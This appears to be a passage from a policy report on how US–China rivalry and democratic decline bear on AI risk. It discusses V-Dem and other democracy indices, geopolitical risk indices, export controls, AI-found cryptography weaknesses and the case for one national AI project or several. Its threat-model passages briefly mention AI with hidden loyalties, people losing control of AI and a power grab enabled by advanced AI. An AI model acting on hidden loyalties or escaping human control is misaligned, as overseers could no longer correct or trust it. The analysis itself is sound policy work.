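Much of this depends on opposition parties, courts and journalists having AI about as good as the government's. Carvalho thinks this could happen if advanced AI becomes cheap to build and run anywhere, which looked more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. But he warns that governments may restrict AI for national security reasons.

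### What foreign threats do to democratic checks

Rivalry gives governments reasons to centralize control of AI. In Carvalho's account, the United States wants to beat China, so it funds the leading AI companies, exempts them from some rules and protects their models from spies. It also wants control over any AI that could help design weapons of mass destruction. Each decision is defensible, but together they merge the companies with the military and intelligence agencies.

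The political scientist Douglas Gibler argues in *The Territorial Peace* (2012) that threats to a country's land generally centralise power. Citizens who fear invasion rally behind their leader, and opposition parties find it risky to object. The leader builds a large army and weakens the institutions that could block him. Gibler's statistical tests link territorial threats to larger armies and fewer institutions that can block the leader. Causation could also run the other way, since autocrats may start more disputes over land.

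His theory fits the United States imperfectly, because China isn't trying to take American territory. It should fit Taiwan much better, yet Taiwan became a democracy in the 1990s and has remained one under constant threat.

Threats other than invasion can also weaken checks on power. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush's approval in Gallup polls rose from 51% to 90%. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks, and only one senator voted against it. This unity between the parties was one reason the law got so little scrutiny. The government later used the act to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The public learned the details in 2013, and Congress ended the programme in 2015.

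Rivalry with China may not reduce partisan division in the United States. In *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?*, Rachel Myrick (2021) found little evidence that foreign threats have this effect. She studied congressional speeches and opinion polls and ran a survey experiment about a Chinese threat.

Foreign threats have sometimes led governments to expand rights, as when European countries extended the vote during wartime. The historian Mary Dudziak argues in *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000) that American officials supported desegregation partly because racism at home was helping Soviet propaganda abroad. But the Cold War also led to loyalty investigations of government employees.

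AI could make the harmful effects of foreign threats more common than the helpful ones. A government with automated forces would have less need to offer citizens the vote in return for fighting, but foreign threats would still give it reasons for secrecy and emergency powers. A government that cared about its reputation would still want to look better than its rival, and this might restrain it.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

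In late 2026, AI companies and the US government had to decide how much to reveal about discoveries that could help a foreign rival. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption used online. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, urged operators of classified systems to replace older encryption faster.

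Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement on 5 December that they had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when" (Anthropic, 2026). They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers.

There are good reasons to keep the details secret for now. An encryption weakness is most dangerous after it is discovered and before banks, hospitals and governments have replaced the faulty encryption. Even Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish replacing theirs until the first half of 2027. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that some intelligence officials also feared that China could steal the work.

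Accounts differ on whether the government also tried to stop the research. VandeHei reports that the administration asked the companies to pause it, and that it was unclear whether all of them complied. *NSA Weighs Limits on AI Cryptography Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the NSA was considering restrictions. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that on 8 December the agency disputed reports that it had asked for a pause.

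The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser had already objected to slowing the research (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She supports careful disclosure, which gives defenders time to respond, but argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Cryptographers also learn to trust a code by trying to break it.

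She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but others share her view. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that independent experts as well as companies thought research controls would hurt national security. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, warns that limits could leave the US government more exposed.

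A pause could still help if American companies were far ahead and their findings were easy to steal. But two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others may soon do the same. This favours Goldwasser's side.

In the 1970s, the NSA influenced the design of a new American encryption standard. Outsiders couldn't examine the decisions behind it, so for years they could not be sure which of the agency's interventions had made the standard safer. IBM researchers had discovered a powerful way of breaking codes, now called differential cryptanalysis, and kept it secret after talking to the NSA. They strengthened the standard against it without explaining why, and academics published the method only around 1990. The NSA had also persuaded IBM that a short key was enough, and in 1998 a digital-rights group built a machine that broke the standard in under three days.

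Secrecy caused similar problems in 2026. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) wrote on 4 December that academic cryptographers had been largely silent about the unpublished findings. As he understood it, those who knew the details had promised to keep them secret and risked losing access to further information if they spoke. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes cybersecurity experts struggling to judge how serious the threat was while cryptocurrency prices plunged.

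More importantly for democratic checks, VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" but thinks the government's approach is smart. The reviews may well have prevented harm, since he considers the NSA the only federal agency with enough skilled people to do them. But the public can't tell why officials rejected a model, or whether they would be harder on a company that had criticised the president, which is a reasonable worry after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

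Congress could reduce it without publishing any technical secrets. A law could require the NSA to report each decision to members of both parties and let the company appeal to a judge.

### One project or several

Governments that want secrecy and central control may merge frontier AI development into a single national project. If several American companies are cutting their tests short because they fear falling behind one another, merging them would remove that pressure. A single project could also spend more on safety and guard its models better against theft. The fear of China would remain, however, and China might respond by speeding up.

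Forethought advises against a single project to develop advanced AI unless other risks make it necessary. With only one project, no outside auditor would have AI good enough to check its systems for hidden loyalties. The project would have less reason to share its best models without competitors. The army and the government would depend on the same supplier, so a single hidden loyalty or security flaw could affect both.

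An example with invented numbers shows how the choice depends on the strength of democratic checks:

| Chance of | Several companies | One project |
|---|---|---|
| People losing control of AI | 10% | 6% |
| A power grab if checks are strong | 1% | 3% |
| A power grab if checks are weak | 3% | 10% |

Suppose the two disasters are equally bad and never happen together. If checks are strong, merging the companies lowers the total risk from 11% to 9%. If checks are weak, merging raises it from 13% to 16%, even though the project is as good at keeping AI under control as it is when checks are strong. Rivalry can therefore push a country towards a single project when democratic decline has made such a project most dangerous.

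The Manhattan Project is a mildly encouraging precedent. Congress funded it, although most members did not know what it was, and in 1946 put nuclear work under a civilian commission. But nobody could use an atomic bomb to replace the legislators and officials who made that change, as someone might with advanced AI.

For any single AI project, Forethought recommends oversight by legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries. It also recommends dividing authority among the project's leaders and letting several organisations sell access to the models. Congress would be best placed to require these conditions before funding the project. If it waited until a few people controlled AI far stronger than anyone else's, it might no longer be able to impose them.

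## Measuring democratic decline

Whether a country should merge its AI companies into one project depends partly on how strong its democratic checks are, so it helps to measure them. The most detailed attempt comes from the Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) Institute at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. Its Liberal Democracy Index scores countries from 0 to 1 on their elections, civil liberties and limits on the executive. V-Dem gave the United States 0.75 for 2024 and 0.57 for 2025.

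### From expert ratings to a score

A research assistant can look up some of what goes into the index, such as who has the right to vote. Most of it requires judgement, for instance about whether the legislature would investigate officials who broke the law. V-Dem tries to put each question that requires judgement to at least five experts on the country. Most of the experts are academics, and normally at least three of the five are citizens or permanent residents of the country. V-Dem turns away people with close ties to a political party or senior officials. It keeps the experts' names secret because some governments might punish them.

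The experts usually choose from answers numbered 0 to 4, each with a description. One person's 3 may be another's 2, so the numbers shouldn't simply be averaged. Suppose Ann gives Congress a 3 for its willingness to investigate and Ben gives it a 2. They also rate the same imaginary country, and Ann gives it a 2 and Ben a 1. Ben seems to rate one point more harshly than Ann, so they probably agree about Congress.

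V-Dem's statistical model makes adjustments of this kind for thousands of experts at once. It uses their ratings of imaginary countries, along with ratings from several hundred experts who have rated more than one real country. It also gives less weight to people whose ratings tend to go up when everyone else's go down. The model produces a best estimate with a range around it, which is wider when the experts disagree or when few answered. V-Dem often reports a 68% range, which has about a two-in-three chance of containing the true value if the model is right.

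V-Dem then groups the answers into eight components. Five of them make up an electoral score: the right to vote, whether voters choose their leaders, clean elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression. The other three make up a liberal score: legislative limits on the executive, judicial limits on the executive, and equality before the law together with individual liberty. The formula for the index is

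index = 0.25 × E + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × E × L

where L is the liberal score and E is the electoral score raised to the power of 1.585. The power marks down countries with mediocre elections, so that an electoral score of 0.5 counts as only 0.33. The last term rewards countries that do well on both scores. Strong courts therefore add less to the index in a country without real elections.

### The American score

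The US electoral score fell from 0.84 in 2024 to 0.74 in 2025. Working backwards through the formula, the liberal score must have fallen from about 0.89 to about 0.74. The formula also shows what would have happened if only one of them had changed:

| | Electoral score | Liberal score | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| If only the electoral score had fallen | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
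| If only the liberal score had fallen | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 2025 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.57 |

Each score accounts for about half of the drop. This is surprising at first, because there was no national election in 2025 for the experts to rate. But the electoral score includes freedom of expression, which fell a long way. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem's annual report, give figures for each component:

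| Component | Earlier score | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative limits on the executive | 0.86 (2024) | 0.61 |
| Freedom of expression | 0.94 (2023) | 0.73 |
| Equality before the law and individual liberty | 0.94 (2023) | 0.82 |
| Judicial limits on the executive | 0.90 (2024) | 0.84 |
| Freedom of association | 0.94 (2024) | 0.91 |

The scores for the right to vote, the choice of leaders and clean elections did not change in 2025. V-Dem's experts rate most election questions only in election years, so the 2025 index reuses their ratings of the 2024 election. That part of the index could not fall in 2025, whatever the government did to prepare for the next vote.

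Nord and colleagues write that legislative limits fell by one third, although the fall is 29% by their own figures. This is still by far the largest one-year fall in American history, and it left legislative limits at their lowest level in over 100 years.

The United States' drop in the whole index was about three times as large as any other country's that year, and its rank fell from 20th to 51st of 179 countries. Only 36 of V-Dem's 25,464 yearly country scores since 1789 were further below the previous year's score. The largest one-year drop was 0.49, in the Netherlands in 1940, when Germany invaded.

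V-Dem's 68% range for the 2025 score is 0.51 to 0.62. Even the top of that range is well below 0.75, so ordinary disagreement among the experts is unlikely to explain the drop. The rank is less reliable, because a country that moved from 0.51 to 0.62 would overtake many others.

### Other measures

Freedom House, an American non-profit organisation, scores countries out of 100. The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), a research firm, scores them out of 10. Pew Research Center's *Democracy indicators show a decline in America’s standing in recent years* compares their scores with V-Dem's. From 2005 to 2015, Freedom House's score for the United States fell from 93 to 90, while V-Dem's rose from 0.79 to 0.85, so the indices can disagree even on the direction of change. Freedom House's score has since fallen to the low 80s, though the organisation still classes the country as free. The EIU's score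 fell from 8.22 in 2006 to 8.05 in 2015. For 2025, the EIU ranked the United States 34th and singled it out as an exception in a year when democracy scores stabilised worldwide, according to Food Logistics' *U.S. Democracy Deteriorates Following President Trump’s Inauguration*.

Two American projects found steeper falls. The Century Foundation, a progressive research group, scored the United States 79 out of 100 in its *United States Democracy Meter 2024 Scoring* (2026) and 57 in its *United States Democracy Meter 2025 Scoring* (2026). Its score for the executive branch fell from 9 out of 10 to 3.

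Bright Line Watch regularly asks political scientists to rate American democracy from 0 to 100. In *Experts now rate the U.S. as a "mixed" or "illiberal" democracy*, Morris reports a rating of 54, between the 49 experts had given Israel in April 2025 and the 60 they had given Mexico. The U.S. rating was back up to 60 in a later survey, conducted from December to January.

These measures all show American democracy weakening in 2025, but by different amounts. V-Dem's score fell by 24% and the Century Foundation's by 28%, while Freedom House's fell much less, partly because the measures count different things. Freedom House spreads its points over 25 questions, on subjects as varied as party competition and religious freedom, so a country can lose only a few points if its Congress stops investigating the president. The agreement on direction is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the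 raters follow the same news and can read one another's reports.

### Are the experts too gloomy?

Andrew Little and Anne Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, tested whether democracy is declining worldwide using facts that take little judgement to record. They found that ruling parties had lost elections at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s. From 2000 to 2018, leaders reached the end of their permitted terms in 234 cases and seriously tried to stay on in 60 of them, with no clear trend. More journalists were in jail, but fewer were being murdered for their work. Over the decade in which these measures mostly held steady, average democracy scores from V-Dem and Freedom House fell slightly.

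Little and Meng suspect that alarming news coverage has made experts rate democracies more harshly. V-Dem's model can correct for one expert being harsher than another. But if both read the same articles and lower their scores for Congress, the model will record a decline even if Congress hasn't changed. Little and Meng accept that leaders may instead have found subtler ways to undermine democracy, which their measures would miss, but they think people who say democracy is declining need to prove that this has happened.

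Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues defended V-Dem's method against criticism in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They concede that the model probably couldn't correct for all of a country's experts becoming stricter at once. But they argue that if experts had become more pessimistic in general, scores should have fallen nearly everywhere. Instead, V-Dem's electoral scores from 2012 to 2022 clearly fell in 32 countries, clearly rose in 11 and did not change significantly in more than 100. V-Dem also lets experts revise their old ratings, and more pessimistic experts might have lowered theirs, but fewer than 1.4% changed any from 2019 onwards, and those who did were not consistently more pessimistic.

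They also argue that counting elections is a poor way to detect executive aggrandizement, because a leader can weaken the courts and the press without stuffing a ballot box. *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, Freedom House's reply, likewise attributes the disagreement to the range of things each side measures. In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng answered that none of their critics disputed their finding that electoral competition had held up. Both sides could be right if leaders are leaving elections alone while weakening other checks.

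V-Dem researchers later ran an experiment to test whether their experts' pessimism about democracy worldwide affects how they rate particular countries. *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 334 of these experts, 88% of whom thought democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. Half answered a question about the world before one about the country they knew best, and the other half answered in the opposite order. If pessimism about the world does affect country ratings, the experts who were asked about the world first should be more negative about the country they knew best.

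On a scale from 0 (a substantial decline in democracy) to 1 (a substantial improvement), those who thought about the world first rated their country at 0.31 and the others rated theirs at 0.35, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers also asked about the quality of local restaurants, and those ratings did differ significantly, at 0.63 and 0.71 respectively. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that experts can keep their general mood out of their judgments about their subject.

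That conclusion is a little too strong. The data are compatible with an effect on democracy ratings as large as 0.11, which is more than the effect on restaurants. Changing the order of two questions is also a much weaker influence than years of worrying headlines. The experiment makes a large bias less likely but can't rule out a modest one.

### Disputes over the 2025 figure

Little and Meng wrote about global averages up to about 2021, so they were not disputing the American score for 2025. Measures like theirs would barely reflect what happened in the United States that year, because the incumbent party had lost the 2024 presidential election and the constitution still limited presidents to two terms.

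Liberty Nation's *Experts Say Democracy Is Eroding but Their Bias Is Showing* argues that the recent ratings are biased because they rely on left-leaning scholars. If those scholars were equally harsh about every president, the bias would lower the 2024 and 2025 scores alike and have little effect on the drop between them. But if they were lenient towards Joe Biden and severe towards Donald Trump, it would exaggerate the drop, since Trump replaced Biden in January 2025. V-Dem publishes each expert's ratings anonymously, so outsiders can check how far the experts disagreed but not how they vote. Bright Line Watch's rating rose to 60 while Trump was still president, which suggests that experts don't simply mark him down in every survey.

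Some of the decline is probably ordinary party politics, with a Republican Congress deferring to a Republican president. But one party has often controlled both Congress and the White House, and legislative limits on the president had never before fallen nearly as far in a single year.

Some of the evidence can be counted. Nord and colleagues note that Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025 while Congress passed 49 laws, most of them on minor matters, and that he dismissed inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside the government, at 17 or more agencies. These facts make it hard to deny that checks on the president weakened, but they can't establish that the drop was 0.18 rather than, say, 0.12.

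In a commentary printed in the same report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators also call some of its conclusions overstated and its language inflated. They mainly object to the claim of a steep global decline. The world average on the Liberal Democracy Index fell only from 0.374 to 0.372 in 2025, and 175 of 179 countries had no statistically significant change. They also consider the cut-offs between types of regime arbitrary, which weakens the report's headline claim that the United States is no longer a "liberal democracy". They do not dispute the American score, and they call its drop the largest in the country's history.

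### Which parts matter most for AI

The index can give very different countries the same score. A country with an electoral score of 0.65 and a liberal score of 0.88 would get 0.57, the same as the United States. Its elections would be worse, but its courts and legislature would be better able to stop a dangerous military AI project in the near term. For questions about AI, the component scores are therefore a better starting point than the total.

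Legislative limits probably matter most, given Congress's power over laws and budgets. V-Dem's measure of these limits includes two questions about oversight of the executive. From 2023 to 2025, the American score for whether Congress investigates the executive in practice fell from 3.7 to 2.3 out of 4, and the score for oversight by bodies other than Congress fell from 3.2 to 1.4. Nord and colleagues describe both as congressional oversight, but according to V-Dem's own release statement, the second concerns other watchdogs. Officials in these other bodies are the most likely to have access to a classified AI programme, so the second score may be the most worrying number in the American data.

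The score for judicial limits fell much less, to 0.84. This fits the government's compliance with the injunction in Anthropic's lawsuit, but the score could fall quickly if a president began to ignore rulings on national security.

V-Dem also recorded a significant fall in impartial administration, one of its questions under equality before the law. Impartial administration matters for the agencies that test AI models. But V-Dem's experts rate the whole civil service, so the government could dismiss every AI tester it employs without much effect on the score.

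Freedom of expression matters for researchers as well as for the press and whistleblowers. The measure of it includes a rating for academic and cultural freedom, which also fell. University researchers can publish findings that AI companies would prefer to keep private, but a government that controls their grants can discourage them from doing so.

The right to vote rarely changes in established democracies, so measuring it is less useful for assessing AI safety from year to year. Clean elections matter more, because voters need them to remove a government that has disabled the other checks.

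The index is of little use for tracking China, which already has one of the lowest scores. If Xi Jinping took still more power from other Party leaders, China's score could barely fall, even though the change could make Chinese decisions about AI more dangerous.

### How far the index lags behind events

V-Dem publishes its scores each March, and they describe the situation on the previous 31 December. In December 2026 the latest American score is therefore almost a year old. It predates the Pentagon's action against Anthropic, the White House accord with AI companies and the reports of secret government reviews of unreleased models. Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) appeared the day after V-Dem's annual report and already discussed a Senate debate on voter registration that was too recent for the data.

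The congressional elections of November 2026 show how long V-Dem's figures can lag behind events. V-Dem called the elections a critical test, and its experts' ratings of how fairly the elections were run should appear around March 2027. Reuters reported that the Democrats won. If the new Congress starts to investigate the executive when it meets in January 2027, V-Dem's figures will not reflect the improvement until about March 2028, and AI companies may release several generations of models before then.

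Scores for past years can also change, because experts revise their ratings and new experts join. V-Dem warns on its *Download the data* page that comparing figures from different releases can be misleading. A measure of how much the United States has changed since 2024 is therefore more reliable if both years' scores come from the newest release.

Bright Line Watch is faster, since it runs more than one survey a year, but a change of a few points between surveys may be noise. Researchers can also record individual events, such as the dismissal of an inspector general or the defiance of a court order. *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (Democratic Erosion Consortium, 2024) recommends event data for following how democratic decline, and resistance to it, unfold. These records can be up to date within days, but a list of events doesn't show how serious each one is, and it tends to grow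 when reporters pay more attention. It can also shrink while conditions are getting worse, if the government frightens reporters into silence.

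## Measuring rivalry between major powers

V-Dem provides a single democracy score for people to debate, but rivalry has no such standard measure, so researchers piece it together from newspapers, votes, military records and trade rules. These sources bear on three things. The first is hostility, or how badly each government would take the other's success, which is close to what race models call enmity. The second is the balance of capability, or who is ahead and by how much. The third is day-to-day tension, or how much the two governments are currently quarrelling.

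Tension between two powers, the balance between their arsenals, and the number of weapons each keeps for use against the other don't always change together. When Richard Nixon went to Moscow in May 1972 to sign the missile agreements, tension was low and the two arsenals were roughly matched, yet each side kept thousands of nuclear warheads for use against the other.

### Counting newspaper articles

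In *Measuring Geopolitical Risk*, Federal Reserve economists Caldara and Iacoviello (2022) introduced the best-known index, which tracks the monthly share of articles in ten American, British and Canadian newspapers that discuss wars, terrorism and military threats. An article counts if, for instance, "war" appears within two words of "fear" or "risk", unless it also contains a word such as "movie" or "anniversary". They scale the share so that its average for 1985 to 2019 is 100.

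If the newspapers print 30,000 articles in a month and 1,050 of them match, the share is 3.5%. If the average share in the base period is 3%, the index is 3.5 ÷ 3 × 100, or about 117. *Geopolitical Risk & Supply Risk Data Source*, a compilation of the series, gives a share of 3.50% and an index of 116.70 for February 2026.

Then the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. The same compilation puts the daily index at 369 on 1 March, and *Gulf war tensions push geopolitical risk index to 9/11 highs* (Aris, 2026) reports that it reached its highest level since 2001. Very little of this rise concerned China, so the worldwide index is a poor measure of the rivalry that matters most for AI.

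Keyword searches also make many mistakes. *The AI-GPR Index* (Iacoviello and Tong, 2026) quotes error rates for the original index, which imply that its search picks out about 33 of every 1,000 articles. About 7 of these are not really about geopolitical risk, and the search misses about 25 that are, so it finds only about half of the relevant articles. This does less harm than it might seem to, because an index can miss half the relevant articles every month and still rise and fall at the right times.

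Iacoviello and Tong had one of OpenAI's small language models read the openings of 4.6 million articles and score each from 0 to 1. A person checked a sample and found that 13% of the articles flagged by the model were irrelevant, compared with 21% for the keyword search. The model can also identify who started a confrontation and who was the target, so it can produce an index for a single pair of countries. In June 2026, Econbrowser's *Invaluable New Geopolitical Risk Indexes* (2026) noted how far the index for the United States and China had fallen in the preceding months. Tension between the two countries was easing in the same half-year that worldwide risk reached a 25-year high.

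An older index covers only the United States and China. Rogers, Sun and Webster first published it in *US–China Tensions* in 2021, and Rogers has since refined it with other colleagues. It is based on articles in seven American newspapers that mention both countries and a disputed issue and include a word that suggests tension. The index jumped when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and when Canada arrested a Huawei executive in 2018. In the 2021 version it peaked at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the two governments blamed each other for the virus, a source of tension that gave nobody much reason to build AI faster.

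Good news can also raise these indices. In Caldara and Iacoviello's historical data, articles about nuclear threats peaked in August 1963, a hopeful month in which the Limited Test Ban Treaty was signed. A summit on AI risk could have the same effect, since it is hard to report on one without mentioning danger.

The indices also depend on whose newspapers researchers count. Caldara and Iacoviello publish separate figures for 44 countries, but these reflect the American view of each. Banco de España's *General and Bilateral Geopolitical Risk (GPR) Indices for 34 Economies* uses each country's own press instead. This works less well where the government controls the press. Chinese newspapers, for example, may report little tension in a given month only because officials wanted it that way.

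Caldara and Iacoviello concede that their index may miss developments that take years, such as the fall of communism. Jiménez (2026), at the research arm of the Spanish bank BBVA, built a measure to capture such slow changes, using factors such as military relevance and ideological distance. It has risen steadily since the early 2000s, and by 2025 it had reached the levels of the late Cold War. The measure covers the whole world, not just the major powers, but it suggests that a few calm months in the news can occur during a long deterioration.

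### United Nations votes

The simplest diplomatic measure of rivalry is how often two countries vote alike in the UN General Assembly, which votes on dozens of resolutions a year. However, this measure changes with the agenda. If the United States and China agree about peacekeeping and disagree about Israel, a year with more resolutions on Israel will make them look further apart even if neither country's position has changed.

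*Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data* (Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten, 2017) uses UN votes to place every country on a single line according to its attitude to the American-led liberal order. The distance between two countries on the line measures their disagreement. The model takes account of what the resolutions are about, using those that return almost unchanged as fixed points. A country that keeps voting the same way on them stays roughly where it was. The published estimates run from 1946 to 2012, and Voeten has extended them since. The United States sits near one end, far from China.

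Using UN General Assembly votes to measure rivalry assumes that the American-led order stands for the same thing throughout the period studied. In February 2025 the United States voted with Russia against a resolution condemning the invasion of Ukraine, while China abstained. A vote like that moves the United States' measured position away from its allies and towards China's, yet Trump was raising tariffs on Chinese goods at the time, and by April they had reached 145%. The voting record also contains little about AI. The Assembly adopted its first two AI resolutions in 2024, one led by the United States and one by China, but both passed by consensus, so there are no votes to analyse.

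### Armed disputes, budgets and war forecasts

The Correlates of War project, an academic effort, records disputes in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. It grades each dispute by how far the states went, up to full-scale war. The records go back to 1816 and are valuable to historians, but the latest edition stops in 2014. More recent counts come from governments with an interest in the results. In October 2023, for example, the Pentagon said that Chinese aircraft had made more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the whole previous decade.

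Military budgets are more up to date, though they measure capability better than hostility. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put American military spending in 2024 at $997 billion and China's at an estimated $314 billion. The gap in capability is smaller than the gap in spending in China's own region, where it matters most, because Chinese wages are lower and the United States spreads its forces around the world while China concentrates its forces there.

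Forecasts of war reflect both hostility and capability, and they are easy to misread. In a February 2025 Atlantic Council survey, about 65% of some 350 strategists agreed that China would try to take Taiwan by force within ten years. That figure is the share who agreed, not the probability of an invasion. If those who agreed each put the chance at 55%, and everyone else put it at 10%, the average estimate would be 39%. American intelligence agencies were less pessimistic in March 2026, when they assessed that China had no current plan to invade in 2027.

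80,000 Hours estimates a one-in-three chance of great-power war by 2050, which is equivalent to about 1.5% a year, or 14% over a decade. The estimate covers every pair of great powers, so the chance of war between the United States and China must be lower. Nobody can check such a figure against a track record, since the two countries last fought in the Korean War. A low chance of war might also reflect fear of nuclear weapons more than goodwill, in which case the governments could still race to build AI.

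### Export controls

Export controls have the advantage of costing the government that imposes them something, since its own companies lose sales. The recent record, however, doesn't run in one direction:

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Joe Biden's administration issues a worldwide licensing rule for advanced chips and the most powerful closed models | Tighter |
| April 2025 | The US requires licences for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for China | Tighter |
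| May 2025 | Trump's administration drops Biden's worldwide rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | The US decides to allow H20 sales again | Looser |
| December 2025 | Trump says he will allow sales of the stronger H200 | Looser |
| October 2026 | China proposes controls on 23 AI technologies | Tighter |
| November 2026 | The US restricts chips further, including those that Chinese customers rent abroad | Tighter |

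The United States can loosen chip export controls on China for reasons other than friendship. Trump wanted the US government to take 25% of the revenue from H200 sales, which suggests a commercial motive more than trust. Some American officials also argued that selling second-best chips would keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers.

China's draft is just as ambiguous. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft adds 14 banned and 26 restricted technologies across AI, biomedicine and solar power. The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and AI agents that serve national defence or critical infrastructure. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) notes that some transfers have required advance registration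 since 16 October, although the list is still a draft.

Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the proposed controls are officially routine management of technology trade, aimed at no particular country. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) calls them a clear signal of China's resolve to protect core technologies. Global Times' analysts say that China used to import technology and now exports it as well. If they are right, the controls reflect a change in the balance of capability, because a country has little reason to guard technology that nobody else wants. Researchers can't tell from a count of new controls whether a country imposed them to protect valuable technology or out of hostility.

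### Joint papers and the movement of researchers

Scientific ties are a slower measure of rivalry. According to Stanford University's AI Index, the number of AI papers with both American and Chinese authors roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, but grew by only about 2% in 2021. *Wired* counted 141 such papers among the 5,290 (about 3%) at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the largest in the field. The share was much the same in 2024.

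A steady 3% is mildly reassuring about university research. It is less informative about frontier AI, because the leading American companies publish little of what makes their models better. Shares can also mislead, because they can fall while collaboration grows. If Chinese universities doubled their output and their joint work with Americans grew by half, the joint share of Chinese papers would fall by a quarter.

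The movement of researchers is relevant to measuring both hostility and capability. The think tank MacroPolo tracked where the people who wrote the best papers at the same conference worked. Between 2019 and 2022, the share in China rose from 11% to 28%, while the share in the United States fell from 59% to 42%. Most Chinese researchers who had already emigrated seem to have stayed abroad. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were at American institutions in 2019, and 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China's growing share therefore comes more from researchers who never left than from those who returned, and a fall in emigration could result from better jobs in China as easily as from worse relations with the United States.

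### The gap between the best models

To measure the gap in months, analysts take the best Chinese model's score and look up when an American model first reached that score. If a Chinese model released in early December scores 60 on a benchmark and an American model first scored 60 in early September, the gap is three months.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka compared downloadable models with closed ones on a broad set of benchmarks. He found that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best downloadable model, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, the research group Epoch AI had estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. These estimates work as a comparison of China with the United States only because the strongest downloadable models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American.

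The choice between these two estimates makes an enormous difference in the two-team race model, where a closer rival forces the leader to take less care. Suppose, as before, that full precautions would add ten months to a project. The model then gives these chances of disaster:

| | Lead of 3 months | Lead of 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity of 1 | 70% | 35% |
| Enmity of 0.6 | 50% | 0% |

The percentages are not exact, but they show that a difference of a few months between two careful measurements of the lead can determine whether the leader has time to be safe. The true lead might be longer than either estimate, because American companies keep stronger models in-house, or shorter, because Chinese companies may do the same or steal an American model. Chinese models may also do better on familiar benchmarks than in real work.

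The balance of power in AI depends on chips as well as models. Bessent's remark that China's chip industry is many years behind is compatible with a three-month gap between models, because training one excellent model takes far fewer chips than running millions of copies. In an intelligence explosion, the side with more chips could pull away from a rival whose best model is nearly as good.

The leading company's margin over its American competitors also matters. It was close to zero in November, when Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied on Epoch's capabilities index.

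### The autumn of 2026

Within eight weeks, the United States and China opened a dialogue on AI and tightened their controls on AI exports. An observer who updated after each event would have kept changing her mind:

| 2026 | Event | The obvious conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 24 September | China announces that the two governments have held their first AI dialogue under the trade talks | Relations are improving |
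| 16 October | China publishes its draft controls | Relations are getting worse |
| 16 November | The US tightens its chip controls | Relations are getting worse |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet warmly in Shenzhen | Relations are improving |

The contradiction largely disappears once tension, hostility and capability are distinguished. The meetings are evidence that tension was low. The American controls were an attempt to preserve a lead in capability, which the US government would probably want however well the presidents got on. Neither is good evidence that hostility changed. Governments can set up a channel for AI incidents, as these two did, and still care just as much about who builds superintelligence first.

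To show that its hostility had fallen, a government would have to put its own position at risk, for example by letting its rival catch up in a technology it could have withheld, or by slowing its own developers without being sure that the rival would follow. Neither government did anything of the kind that autumn. The dialogue may well have made an accidental war less likely, but it would have changed almost nothing in the race models, because enmity and the lead were about the same in December as in September.

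## Tracking both conditions together

The friendly summits of autumn 2026 and the fall in the American democracy score don't show whether any AI company is testing its models less carefully than it otherwise would. To find out, an observer has to identify what each political condition is supposed to damage and check whether the damage has happened.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps the steps from hazard to harm for six AI risks. The biological path is fairly direct. Someone uses an AI design tool to make a pathogen and releases it, and people die. The geopolitical path can be longer, running from an AI race through rising tension to war, and Chin doesn't specify what triggers the war because almost anything could. An index of tension covers only the early part of that path, so it is more useful alongside something measured inside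 the AI industry.

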